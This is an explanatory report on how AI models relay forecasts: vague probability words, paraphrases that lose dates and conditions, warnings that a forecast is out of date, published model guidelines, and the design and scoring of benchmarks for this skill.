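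"Possible" is more ambiguous. Petridis and colleagues describe earlier studies in which people read it as about 37% on average, but were split into two groups: one read it as close to 0% and the other as close to 50%.

The same probability word can also mean different things in different sentences. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) summarizes experiments in which people read a probability word as a higher number when the event was common. When events were equally common, they read it as a higher number if the consequences were more severe. So a "likely" flood may sound more probable than a "likely" event that is just as common but less harmful, even if the forecaster meant 65% for both.

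Rewording "likely to fail" as "unlikely to succeed" also changes the forecast. In the human studies that Petridis and colleagues used, the average readings of "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85%, not 100%. If readers take "likely" to mean 70%, then "the talks are likely to fail" leaves a 30% chance of success, while "the talks are unlikely to succeed" suggests 15%. The gap is 15 points whatever "likely" means, so a model that rewords the first phrase as the second makes success sound less probable.

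Language models can interpret words such as "possible" and "unlikely" differently from people. Petridis and colleagues had 19 models assign probabilities to 11 such expressions. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and gave similar probabilities for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". But they gave "possible" about 51%, compared with 37% for people, and most also gave "unlikely" a higher probability than people did. If a source says that a shortage is "possible" and a model reports this as "about a 50% chance", the number comes from the model and may be far from what the source meant.

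Turning numbers into words is also risky. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models sets of 100 probability estimates for an event such as a flood. The models had to choose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the estimate was.

GPT-5.4 expressed likelihood well. Its phrases were off by an average of 8 percentage points from the values that published scales assign them. The other models' errors were mostly between 24 and 41 points. A model with a 25-point error might describe a 35% chance with a phrase meant for 60%. All nine models tended to overstate how likely the event was, though GPT-5.4 did so by only about one point. Six of the nine were small models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, so the larger errors may not be typical of leading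 chatbots.

Every model was worse at describing uncertainty than likelihood. On a scale where 1 is best, GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood but 0.37 for uncertainty, or 0.57 under another reasonable way of scoring. The models mostly chose middling phrases such as "somewhat certain", whether the estimates were close together or far apart. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues then gave the models the summary figures instead of having them work these out from the 100 estimates. Scores didn't improve, which suggests that the difficulty was in choosing the words. A model relaying a range should therefore give the range itself, such as "between 55% and 70%", because it is more informative than a phrase like "somewhat uncertain".

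Fixed scales are a common remedy for vague words. Doctors and intelligence analysts use standard lists of terms, and the UN's climate panel defines "likely" as a probability of at least 66%. Scales make experts more consistent, but they don't help a reader who has never seen them. A model that relays a term from a scale should therefore include the definition: "The panel considers this likely, which it defines as a chance of at least 66%."

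People who are uncomfortable with statistics often misread numbers. Words are easier to grasp, but one reader may take "likely" to mean 70% and another 90%. A model should therefore usually give the forecaster's figure and describe it in words, as in "a 70% chance, so likely but far from certain". None of these studies tested the two together, so the size of the benefit is unclear, but including the figure takes up almost no space.

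If the forecaster described the likelihood only in words, the model should quote those words and not add a number, which would make the forecast sound more exact than it was. For example, the model could write, "The ministry called a shortage 'possible' but gave no probability."

### One forecast in three careless paraphrases

The following forecast is invented. Suppose that a port authority publishes this in its bulletin:

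"As of 9 November 2026, we estimate a 55–70% chance that the new terminal will open by June 2027, assuming the dockworkers' strike ends this year."

A local newspaper paraphrases the bulletin, a website paraphrases the newspaper, and a chatbot paraphrases the website.

| Paraphrase | What it loses |
|---|---|
| Newspaper: "The port authority has said that the new terminal will likely open by June 2027, as long as the dockworkers' strike ends this year." | The date of the forecast, and the 55–70%, which has become "likely" |
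| Website: "The port authority expects the new terminal to open by June 2027." | The strike, and the word "likely" |
| Chatbot: "The new terminal will open in June 2027." | The port authority, and any sign that this is a forecast; "by June" has also become "in June" |

Readers of the newspaper's version may put very different numbers on "likely". Without the date, "this year" is also ambiguous. Someone who finds the article in January could think the forecast runs to the end of 2027.

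The website's omission of the strike changes the forecast most. Suppose the strike has an even chance of ending this year, and the terminal can't open by June unless the strike ends. The chance of opening by June is then half of 55–70%, or about 28–35%. The port authority thinks the terminal will probably open on time if the strike ends, but the website has turned this into a prediction that it will. A user who sees only the last version can't look up the forecaster and has no reason to suspect that there was one.

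A faithful version needs no more space than the newspaper used:

"On 9 November, the port authority gave the terminal a 55–70% chance of opening by June 2027 if the strike ends by 31 December."

Both sentences have 24 words. The faithful one omits "new" and "dockworkers'", which a user asking about this terminal doesn't need, to make room for the date and the range. It also replaces "this year" with 31 December, so the deadline will still be clear to someone who reads the answer in January.

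## Telling the reader that a forecast may be out of date

Even a complete restatement of a forecast can leave the reader to work out whether it still holds. Suppose that on 5 December 2026 a user asks whether the new port terminal will open by June. The model has the port authority's forecast of 9 November, a 55–70% chance if the dockworkers' strike ends this year. It has also found a report that on 2 December the dockworkers voted to stay on strike until at least mid-January. It could add either of these warnings to the forecast:

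- *General disclaimer:* "Please note that my information may be outdated."
- *Specific warning:* "The dockworkers have since voted to strike into January, so this forecast from 9 November no longer applies. The port authority's next bulletin, due on 14 December, should have a new one."

The specific warning gives the forecast's date, what has changed since then and where a current figure will appear, so a user who has to book a ship can decide to wait nine days for the bulletin. The general disclaimer is about the model rather than the forecast, so the user can only respond by trusting the whole answer a little less.

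A disclaimer that appears on every answer also can't help a reader tell stale forecasts from current ones. Suppose 20% of the forecasts a model relays are stale. If the model puts the same disclaimer on all of them, each one still has a 20% chance of being stale. If it instead puts a warning on 80% of the stale forecasts and 10% of the current ones, about 67% of the forecasts with a warning are stale, compared with about 5% of those without one.

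The general disclaimer is never false and takes no research, whereas a specific warning can be wrong, for example if the model misreads the report about the strike. But a model can usually do better than the general disclaimer, even without information about recent events. It often has the forecast's date and the forecaster's publishing schedule, so it can write, "This is the April forecast, and there have probably been two more since."

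### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

The April 2026 system prompt for Claude Opus 4.7 in the Claude apps, published in Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026), gives January 2026 as the end of the model's reliable knowledge. It tells Claude to answer as a well-informed person in January 2026 would if they were speaking to someone in the present. When Claude recalls current news, it should give the latest information it has, acknowledge that this may be outdated and direct the user to web search. It should avoid confirming or denying claims about later events that it can't check, and mention its cutoff only when relevant.

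A language model passing on a forecast is like a well-informed person whose information stops in January and who is asked about inflation in December. That person would probably begin with "The last projection I saw was from December 2025", not "The central bank projects".

Later prompts shorten these rules but keep their substance. They differ mainly in the cutoff date and in whether they tell Claude to keep caveats brief.

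| Prompt | Reliable knowledge ends | Tells Claude to keep caveats brief? |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, 16 April 2026 | January 2026 | Yes |
| Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | January 2026 | No |
| Fable 5.1, as of 2 September 2026 | June 2026 | Yes |
| Opus 5, 9 November 2026 | May 2026 | Yes |

The Fable 5 row comes from Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), and the Opus 5 row from Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026). Simon Willison, a programmer who tracks changes to these prompts, described the Fable 5.1 version in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026). Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* lists models that came out months after April, so Anthropic has also revised that prompt since then.

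The Opus 5 prompt also contains a notice about events after the model's cutoff. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to two of its models to comply with US export controls, and restored it on 1 July. The notice gives these dates, links to Anthropic's statement and tells Claude that it knows of the events only from the notice. It adds that "things may have developed since this notice", so Claude should search for newer information if it can, and otherwise refer the user to Anthropic's site.

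A developer could use the same format to give a model a recent forecast, but a note about a forecast should include the date when someone last checked it. The notice gives dates for the events but no date of its own. Willison (2026) quoted it on 9 August, and the wording was the same in the prompt of 9 November, so a model that reads "since this notice" can't tell from the notice whether that means a week or three months.

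Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes the character and values the company wants the model to have, asks Claude to be calibrated and open about its confidence. This covers Claude's own beliefs, but not whether someone else's forecast still holds.

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document on how its models should behave. The October 2025 edition (OpenAI, 2025) tells models to express uncertainty whenever doing so would or should influence what the user does, and to take more care when a wrong answer could cause serious harm. It lists outdated information and predictions about the future as separate causes of uncertainty. A stale forecast involves both, but "it might rain" conveys only the second. The reader will take "might" as the forecaster's doubt about the weather and won't suspect that the forecast is a week old.

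Two of OpenAI's other rules need some interpretation before a model can apply them to forecasts:

- *Percentages.* The Spec tells models not to put numbers on their uncertainty unless the user or developer asks. This concerns the model's own doubt. If a political scientist gave a bill a 30% chance, the 30% is part of what the model is reporting, and it should stay.
- *The ranking of answers.* The Spec ranks a confident right answer first, then a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. A superseded figure presented as the current forecast is a wrong answer, so adding "this may be outdated" still leaves it below no answer at all. "In July, the IMF forecast 3.0%" is a right answer, though an incomplete one if the user wants the current figure. By this ranking, the date improves the answer more than the hedge does.

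OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) lists a later update to the Spec, on 18 August 2026, that added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", so the rules on uncertainty may have changed too. The Spec also isn't evidence of what ChatGPT does. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as partly a target, usually up to three months ahead of current models. The same article lists expressing calibrated uncertainty among several behaviors that often need their own training techniques.

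OpenAI and Anthropic both want fewer or shorter caveats. OpenAI's March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing", and Anthropic asks in its recent prompts for most of the response to be on the main answer. This is reasonable, since readers dislike answers full of disclaimers. But a model may then have room for only one sentence of warning, and a general disclaimer would leave no room for a specific one.

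### Where these rules fall short

Anthropic's published rules work best when a model answers from memory and events after its training cutoff may have made the forecast out of date. Many forecasts are out of date for other reasons. The table applies the rules to four cases on 5 December 2026.

| Case | What the rules are likely to produce | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Without search, Claude Opus 5 recalls the IMF's April forecast. | The April figure, a note that it may be outdated, and a suggestion to search | Little, though the model could add that the IMF has probably published two newer forecasts |
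| A search made today finds only a news report of the IMF's July forecast. | The July figure, with no warning, because the model has searched | A check of the July date against the IMF's release calendar |
| A model recalls a 2023 survey of AI researchers. | A warning about events since the model's cutoff | A warning about the years between 2023 and the cutoff |
| A volcanologist gave a 20% chance of an eruption within a year, and nine quiet months have passed. | The 20%, with no warning, because there is no news | A correction for the time that has passed |

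The second case is the most misleading because users who see that the model has just searched the web will naturally assume that the result is current. But a forecast's age depends on its information date, whether the model remembered the forecast or just found it. OpenAI's rule mentions "rapidly changing circumstances", which could cover this case, but it doesn't tell the model to check the date of what it finds.

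In one of the Spec's examples, a user asks for the population of Paraguay. The Spec rejects an answer that gives the 2022 census figure as the current one. It approves an answer in which the model searches first and gives a population of about 6,972,807 "As of January 8, 2025", based on a website's reworking of the latest United Nations data. The approved answer is better, but it dates only the estimate, so the reader can't tell how old the underlying UN data are. A model that copied this pattern for a forecast could write "As of 5 December, the IMF expects 3.0%" when the figure came from July.

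Anthropic may have unpublished instructions on retrieved documents. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about its prompt, the reply described additional blocks for tools such as web search, including guidelines on citation. The model's account of its own prompt may be inaccurate, but it is a good reason not to conclude that Claude has no rules for retrieved documents.

The third case is easy to miss because the warning sounds right. If a model's knowledge ends in May 2026, "there may have been developments since May 2026" implies that the 2023 survey was still a good guide until then. But AI Impacts ran a newer survey in 2024, which the model may well know about. The warning should therefore cover the time since the forecast was made. Another reason not to use the cutoff is that a model's knowledge of a subject can end well before it.

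A forecast can also go out of date during a long task. A model may find a weather forecast or market price on Monday and put it in a report on Thursday, when it is out of date. In October 2026, OpenAI added an experimental option to its developer tools that periodically gives the model the current time (OpenAI, 2026). That would let a model detect that three days have passed, but it would still have to look the forecast up again.

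### How readers respond to warnings

A model's warning helps only if the reader notices it and acts on it, and there is little evidence on whether readers do either. The two experiments below tested warnings about AI answers and other advice. Neither used forecasts, so we can only infer from them how readers would respond to a warning that a forecast may be out of date.

*Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026), the more realistic of the two studies, tested specific warnings in everyday use. The researchers gave 45 frequent chatbot users a browser extension for two weeks. After each answer, a second language model, by default from a different company, checked the exchange for 14 kinds of problem, such as overconfidence and flattery. A small label under the answer then showed whether the second model had found a problem. Users could click the label for an explanation, and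 the extension highlighted the passage concerned.

Nearly all the participants said they had become more aware of possible harms from AI and found the tool clear and not very disruptive. But greater awareness did not necessarily lead to detectable changes in behavior. If staleness warnings work the same way, a reader might see that a forecast is old and still base plans on it. So when a current figure is available, it is better to give the reader that figure than to warn about an old one.

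None of the 14 categories covers outdated information. A developer could add a category for it, but the second model receives only the conversation. It could flag a forecast that has no date, but without a search it couldn't detect that the forecaster had published a newer one.

In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) used a small survey experiment to test general disclaimers, such as "This is general information, not financial advice." The 52 participants rated short passages about finance, medicine and AI. Some passages had no disclaimer, and others had one in small type at the end, in bold at the end or in a banner at the top. Participants then rated how much the disclaimer had influenced them, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very strongly).

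| Disclaimer | Average reported influence |
|---|---|
| None | 3.12 |
| Small type at the end | 3.23 |
| Banner at the top | 3.26 |
| Bold at the end | 3.40 |

The differences were not statistically significant. The first row shows that the ratings are a poor measure of what the disclaimers did, because people who had seen no disclaimer still said that one had moderately influenced them. They may have misunderstood the question or been thinking of disclaimers they had seen on other passages. The ratings therefore can't show that placement makes no difference.

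Written responses in Todkar's study suggest that a disclaimer also risks making readers trust the AI more. Some participants took it as a sign that the AI was honest and aware of its limits, and one wrote that it had increased their confidence in the information. A specific warning could also make a model seem honest, but the reader would at least learn what was wrong with the forecast.

Repeating warnings is probably the greatest danger. Both papers cite older research, much of it on security and privacy warnings, that found people stopped paying attention to warnings they saw repeatedly. Todkar suspects the same of AI disclaimers because, in the passages about AI, the top banner scored 3.11 and no disclaimer scored 3.12, but a gap of 0.01 is no evidence of that. The survey didn't test repetition, and two weeks is too short to show whether people would keep reading Elangovan and colleagues'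 labels for a year. Still, the older research is a good reason to save warnings for the forecasts that need them.

### When to warn

A model should first look for the outcome or a newer version of the forecast and, if it finds one, give that instead of a warning. It should warn the reader only about problems it can't fix, such as a new release it can't open or an event that no forecaster has yet taken into account.

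For the remaining forecasts, OpenAI has a good test, which is whether the warning would or should change what the user does. If a forecast of 3.0% growth would probably be 3.1% now, the difference doesn't matter to someone who is just curious. A day-old forecast of a hurricane's path could send someone to the wrong town, so it needs a warning even in the shortest answer.

Many forecasts need only a date. A model writing on 5 December can say "In October, the IMF forecast world growth of 3.1% this year", because that forecast is still current. Adding "but this may have changed" would make a sound forecast seem doubtful, and readers who often see needless warnings will learn to skip the ones that matter.

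### Where the warning goes and how long it should be

The Spec lets a model put a qualifier near the relevant part of an answer or at the end. For forecasts, the warning should be in the same sentence as the number or the next one. If only one of three forecasts in an answer is stale, the reader can't tell which from a note at the end. A user who copies one paragraph into an email will also lose that note. If the forecast no longer applies at all, the warning should come before the number, because some readers may stop there. These are practical arguments, as neither experiment settles where a warning works best.

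One sentence is usually enough to warn the user that a forecast may be out of date, with a second if the model can say where to find a current figure. When space is short, the model should prioritize the forecast's date, then what has changed, then where to look. It can drop any general disclaimer and openings such as "It is important to note that". Anthropic's Opus 5 prompt tells Claude to avoid similar stock phrases, including "worth noting" and "honest caveat".

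If the same forecast comes up again, the model needn't repeat the warning unless the user seems to have forgotten it or is about to act on the old figure.

### Four warnings in full

The examples below are invented. In each one, the model has searched and is answering on 5 December 2026.

| Problem | What the model could write |
|---|---|
| Superseded, and the new version won't open | "In June, the central bank projected inflation of 2.6% for 2027. It published a new projection in September, which I couldn't open, but it should be on the bank's website." |
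| Overtaken | "On 20 November, the grid operator put the chance of power cuts this winter at 5%. A large power station failed on 1 December, so the risk is probably higher now. I found no newer estimate." |
| Run down | "On 5 March, a volcanologist gave the volcano a 20% chance of erupting within a year. Nine months have passed without an eruption, so the chance for the remaining three is lower, about 5% if the risk was constant." |
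| Unknown date | "A property website predicts that house prices in the city will rise 6% 'next year', but the page has no date or source, so I can't tell which year it means." |

If a forecast has been replaced and the model can open the new version, it can give the new figure without a warning. It should mention the old figure only if the user has seen it, as in "The IMF now forecasts 3.1% for 2026. The 3.0% you mention is from July."

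The warning about power cuts gives the direction of the change because "the risk is probably higher" is more useful than "the risk may have changed". It doesn't give a new percentage because that would be the model's own estimate and would need to be labelled as one. "I found no newer estimate" is safer than "there is no newer estimate", since a search can miss one.

For the volcano, the reason for the warning matters as much as the new figure. A user who reads only that the forecast is nine months old may assume there has been news and go looking for it. In the warning, the model explains that the number should be lower because those months have been quiet.

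When a forecast has no date, the model should look for clues to when it was written. If the property website mentions a tax change from April 2026, the model can write "undated, but no earlier than April 2026". If the model finds a dated forecast of the same thing, it should use that instead. An undated forecast from an unnamed source is usually not worth passing on unless the user asked about that page, because even with a warning, the reader can't judge how far to trust it.

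## Testing whether a model relays forecasts well

An answer can give the newest forecast without naming the forecaster, or quote an old forecast accurately without saying that it is old. A single score per answer can't distinguish these failures, so a good test has to score each one separately.

There doesn't appear to be a public benchmark for how well models relay other people's forecasts. Tests of forecasting skill measure how well models make their own. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025), for example, compared models' forecasts with those of experts on Metaculus. A model could do well on such a test and still misreport what the experts predicted. The closest existing tests measure whether a model gives the current answer to a factual question or whether its citations support what it writes.

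### Tests of current answers

FreshQA is a set of hand-written questions, many of them about facts that change. Leading models now do well on it when they can search. In Hu and colleagues' sample, GPT-5.4 correctly answered 85.7% of the FreshQA questions and 54.7% of those from SealQA, a harder set.

*SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests models on questions for which a web search returns conflicting or unhelpful pages. The main set has 111 questions, and a larger one has 254. A language model marks each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. On the larger set, OpenAI's o3 with search correctly answered 39% of the questions whose answers never change, but only 17% of those whose answers typically change within a year, as most forecasts do.

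In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared monthly copies of Wikipedia and had language models turn each changed fact into a question with a current answer and an outdated one. This gave them 96,124 questions, compared with 600 in FreshQA. A model gets 1 point for an accurate answer, 0 for admitting uncertainty and −1 for a wrong or misleading answer.

Llama 3.1 70B answered 93% of the questions accurately and 4% harmfully when it received one passage with the current answer and two irrelevant passages. Adding one outdated passage lowered the accurate share to 81% and raised the harmful share to 15%. The model dates from 2024, so newer ones may do better, but the design is useful because it isolates the harm done by the outdated passage.

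All three tests would give full marks to "The world economy will grow 3.4% in 2027", because that is the IMF's current figure, even though the answer doesn't mention the IMF, October or the Strait of Hormuz. The tests also can't score a forecast that later events have made out of date, since there may be no newer answer to compare it with. Pham and colleagues also excluded questions whose answers change too often, which would rule out market prices and weather forecasts.

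### Tests of citations

Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, audited the citations of nine public search and research assistants in August 2025. They asked each one 303 questions: 168 on debated topics and 135 from experts in fields such as meteorology and medicine. They split each answer into statements, and GPT-5 then judged whether each listed source supported each statement. Two of their eight measures matter most here:

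- *Citation accuracy* is the share of citations whose source supports the statement.
- *Unsupported statements* are the share of relevant statements that none of the listed sources supports.

| Assistant | Unsupported statements | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, deep research | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| Gemini, deep research | 53.6% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5, web search | 58.9% | 31.4% |
| YouChat, deep research | 74.6% | 72.3% |
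| Copilot, Think Deeper | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| Perplexity, deep research | 97.5% | 58.0% |

The ranking is rough. The paper's text gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3%, ten points lower than the figure in its table. The paper also reports that 58% of Perplexity's citations support their statements but that almost none of its relevant statements have any support, which is hard to reconcile unless most of the citations were attached to statements that GPT-5 considered irrelevant. When people repeated 100 of GPT-5's judgments about support, the correlation between their judgments and GPT-5's was only 0.62.

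Even a perfect citation test can't detect an outdated forecast, because it only checks whether the source supports the statement. Suppose a model writes on 5 December that the IMF forecasts growth of 3.0% for 2026 and links to the July Update. The citation is accurate, but the IMF has since replaced the figure.

### Building a test

A developer should start with forecasts whose revisions are on record, such as the IMF's four releases in 2026. The developer needs each release's exact figures, conditions, information date, issue date and target date. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) similarly recommends that testers reconstruct numerical data as they stood at the time, including revisions.

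The test should cover all four ways a forecast can go stale. Release histories show when a forecaster superseded a forecast, and outcomes show when it was settled. The constant-rate formula can show roughly how far a forecast has run down. Proving that events have overtaken a forecast is harder, because someone has to judge whether the news would have changed it. The developer can avoid most of this difficulty by choosing cases where the forecaster later revised the forecast and said which news prompted the revision. The August AI forecasts by Lifland and colleagues are an example.

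The developer then asks the model about each forecast at several relay dates and controls which documents it can retrieve. The test might work like this for the IMF's forecast of world growth in 2026.

| Relay date | Documents available | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August | July Update | 3.0%, dated July, with no warning |
| 25 August | July Update and a newer newspaper column that gives 2.4% | 3.0%, dated July, with no warning |
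| 5 December | July Update and October edition | 3.1%, dated October, with no warning |
| 5 December | July Update only | 3.0%, dated July, with a warning that a newer release probably exists |
| 5 December | Neither | No figure presented as current, and a suggestion to check the IMF's website |

The August questions are controls, which a model that warns about everything would fail. A model that never warns would fail the December question in which only the July Update is available. The newspaper column is a decoy. It is newer than the July Update but doesn't replace it, because its 2.4% figure uses market exchange rates.

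This design borrows from *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026), which tested whether language models that grade answers can spot a citation to a replaced document. The test used 48 internet standards that newer ones had replaced. Each had one answer that wrongly cited the old standard and three correct answers: one cited the new standard, one cited the old standard at a date before its replacement, and one cited a different standard that a newer document had updated without replacing. In a pilot, one open model objected to almost every old citation, whatever its date, so it would have scored very well on a test with only faulty answers.

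Each question should also have a direct and an indirect form. *BlindToChange* (2026), which tests whether AI agents notice deaths and changes of office, uses both. A direct question about a forecast would be "What is the IMF's latest forecast for world growth?" An indirect one would be "Write a paragraph about next year's economy for my newsletter." The indirect request may be harder because nothing in it prompts the model to look for a revision.

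Finally, the developer should save all the documents and give every model the same copies. Live search results change from week to week, so two models tested a month apart might get different evidence. The developer should also control the order of the documents. In one of Ouyang and colleagues' comparisons, Llama 3.1 70B scored 79 out of 100 when the newest passages came first and 54 when the oldest did. A small Qwen model scored 5 with the newest first and 48 with the oldest first. A developer who used only one order could therefore mistake a tendency to favor passages in certain positions for skill with dates.

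A test that uses frozen documents can't measure how well a model searches, so a small test with live search is still worth running. It can be small because good questions take a long time to prepare. Pham and colleagues spent more than an hour on each of theirs, and six researchers needed eight months for the whole set. Asking about one forecast at five dates takes less work than finding five forecasts, but the answers will tend to be right or wrong together. The results should therefore include the number of separate forecasts as well as the number of questions.

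### A scoring sheet

Two published lists can help with the marking. *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (Yezza, Fletcher and Verckist, 2025) sorts the errors that journalists found in the BBC and EBU study into detailed categories. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (Sheth, Jonke and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 questions, written by a language model, for checking a summary against its source. Neither list is about forecasts, but together they cover most of what a forecast test needs.

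| Mark | The answer earns it if | Closest items in the toolkit and checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Source | It names the forecaster and doesn't turn one view into a consensus | Misleading attribution (toolkit), widening a claim to a broader consensus (checklist) |
| Dates | It gives the information date or issue date, and the target date, correctly | Wrong chronology (toolkit) |
| Probability | The figure, range or hedge matches the forecaster's | Lost hedges, changed likelihoods and added precision (checklist) |
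| Conditions | It includes every condition that could change the result | Missing material detail (toolkit), missing qualifying condition (checklist) |
| Newest version | It gives the newest release available on the relay date, or the outcome if known | Out-of-date information and out-of-date sources (toolkit) |
| Warning | It warns if the forecast it gives is stale, for the right reason, and otherwise doesn't | Over-confident tone (toolkit) |

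The toolkit includes an example of a stale forecast. In June 2025, Copilot was asked about two NASA astronauts stuck in space and wrote that they were "expected to return to Earth in February", though they had already returned. Yezza and colleagues classify this as an error of chronology. On the scoring sheet, the answer would lose the mark for the newest version because the outcome was known.

Graders should check the source, dates, probability and conditions against the document the model used, and use the release history only to check whether that document was the newest version. Otherwise, a model that faithfully reports an old forecast would lose marks for the figure, date and conditions when its only mistake was using an old version.

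Here is how the sheet works on the port authority's forecast from November. Suppose the bulletin of 14 December lowers the chance from 55–70% to 20–30%, on the condition that the strike ends by 31 January. On 16 December, with both bulletins available, three models answer and link to the bulletin they used:

- *Model A:* "The terminal has a 20–30% chance of opening by June 2027."
- *Model B:* "On 9 November, the port authority gave the terminal a 55–70% chance of opening by June 2027 if the strike ends by 31 December."
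- *Model C:* "On 14 December, the port authority gave the terminal a 20–30% chance of opening by June 2027 if the strike ends by 31 January."

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of current answers | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Test of citations | Probably pass | Pass | Pass |
| Source | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Dates | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Probability | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Conditions | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Newest version | 1 | 0 | 1 |
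| Warning | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A test of current answers can't separate A from C, and a test of citations can't separate B from C. Adding up the marks doesn't solve this, because B would get four out of six and A three, even though a user who relied on B would think the terminal more than twice as likely to open on time as the port authority does. The results should therefore show each mark separately.

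Separate marks may also make the grading slightly more accurate. When Sheth and colleagues had a model score each group of questions in its own call instead of all at once, its accuracy rose from 79.1% to 81.0% on one set of texts and from 77.4% to 78.6% on another. But their checklist would need trimming before a developer used it, because at least five of its 30 questions are about whether the summary presents something uncertain as certain, in slightly different words, so one missing "may" could count five times.

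### Scoring the warnings

Two numbers describe how well a model warns about stale forecasts. *Recall* is the share of stale forecasts the model warns about, and *precision* is the share of its warnings that are about stale forecasts. Suppose a model relays 100 forecasts, of which 40 are stale. It warns about 60 of them, including 36 of the stale ones. Its recall is 36 ÷ 40, or 90%, and its precision is 36 ÷ 60, or 60%.

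The table compares this model with three others on the same 100 forecasts. Accuracy is the share of all 100 that a model handled correctly, whether by warning or by not warning. The F1 score, a common way to combine precision and recall, is twice their product divided by their sum.

| | Stale forecasts with a warning | Current forecasts with a warning | Recall | Precision | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
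| The model above | 36 of 40 | 24 of 60 | 90% | 60% | 72% | 72% |
| A more sparing model | 24 of 40 | 3 of 60 | 60% | 89% | 81% | 72% |
| Always warns | 40 of 40 | 60 of 60 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 57% |
| Never warns | 0 of 40 | 0 of 60 | 0% | None | 60% | 0% |

The top two models have the same F1 score but make very different errors. One misses 4 stale forecasts and gives 24 needless warnings, while the other misses 16 and gives 3. The first is better for hurricane forecasts, and the second may suit casual questions about economic growth. Accuracy is a worse guide than F1 because it ranks a model that never warns above one that always does.

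Precision also depends on how many of the forecasts are stale. If only 10 in 100 were stale, and the first model still warned about 90% of stale forecasts and 40% of current ones, it would give 9 useful warnings and 36 needless ones. Its precision would fall from 60% to 20% even though its behavior hadn't changed. A developer should therefore also report the share of current forecasts that get a warning, which doesn't depend on how many are stale.

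A warning should count only if its reason is right. Shah and colleagues scored their judges this way, giving credit for catching an old citation only if the judge said that a newer document had replaced it. Suppose 10 of the first model's 36 correct warnings were general disclaimers or gave the wrong reason. Its recall would drop to 26 ÷ 40, or 65%, and its precision to 26 ÷ 60, or 43%.

With only 40 stale forecasts, these figures are imprecise. A model that catches 36 of them could have a true recall from about 77% to 96%, so the test can't rank two models that score 85% and 90%.

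### Pitfalls in grading

#### Answer keys that go out of date

*When Benchmarks Age* (2025) found that a considerable share of the questions in five widely used tests of factual knowledge had outdated answers, and Hu and colleagues found the same problem in their reference answers. A model that gives the current answer to such a question loses marks.

Every answer in a forecast test's key should include a relay date, so that it stays correct after the forecast is updated. For example, "On 5 December 2026, the IMF's latest forecast for 2026 was 3.1%" will still be true after the IMF publishes a new figure. A test that uses live search needs a new key for each run. Pham and colleagues record when each answer last changed and when someone should next review it. For a scheduled forecast, the review date can be the date of the next release.

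#### Outcomes that leak into the test

A developer who sets a question in the past has to keep later information out of the documents. Search engines let users exclude pages published after a chosen date, but these filters don't work well enough. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues tested them in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026), using about 390 Metaculus questions whose outcomes were known. They set the filter to the day each question opened and collected roughly 100 pages per question on Google and 90 on DuckDuckGo. At least one page contained major later information for 71% of the questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo. At least one page revealed the answer for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo.

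Some sites had updated an old page without changing its date. Others showed recent headlines in a list of related stories on the same page as an old article. A missing event can also be a clue. One page had a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran that ran to 2025 and included no war, which helped to answer a 2021 question about whether there would be one by 2024.

Leaks made a model look like a much better forecaster. On 93 questions, gpt-oss-120b had a Brier score of 0.24 with clean pages, barely better than answering 50% every time. With pages that contained strong leaks, its score improved to 0.11. In a test of relayed forecasts, a leak could make a model seem good at recognizing stale forecasts when it had only read the outcome. A leak could also lower a model's score, because a model that found October's figure in an "August" page would lose marks for giving a forecast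 that didn't yet exist.

El Lahib and colleagues recommend stronger safeguards or web pages saved at the time. A developer should also remove sidebars and search the saved text for later figures. A model can also know the outcome from its training, and *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* warns that setting an earlier date doesn't remove that risk. Safer options are to use events after the model's knowledge cutoff, or to ask each question first without documents and drop those whose outcome the model already knows.

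In a test of relaying, the model's task is to copy a forecast it remembers and give the source and date. Paleka and colleagues warn about such copying, which spoils a test of forecasting skill.

#### Judges with old knowledge

Most of these tests use a language model as the judge, and the judge's own knowledge may be out of date. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) swapped the reference answer for a different one and asked models to grade against it. The judges often ignored the new reference. The problem almost disappeared when the new reference matched their existing knowledge, so they could follow the instructions but relied more on that knowledge. In one example from *Task Matters* (2025), GPT-4o rejected an answer that matched the supplied text but contradicted its own knowledge. A judge that has learned the IMF's April forecast of 3.2% for 2027 might likewise reject October's 3.4%.

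Giving the judge a list of releases helps only if the list is complete. Shah and colleagues gave their judges both documents and a record of which standards had been replaced, then deleted half of the replacements from the record. Of the 24 faulty answers affected, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 when it had only the documents, but 1 when the record listed the old standard as still in force. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to 9. Warning the judges that the record was incomplete restored most of the lost catches for three of the four models, but false alarms also returned.

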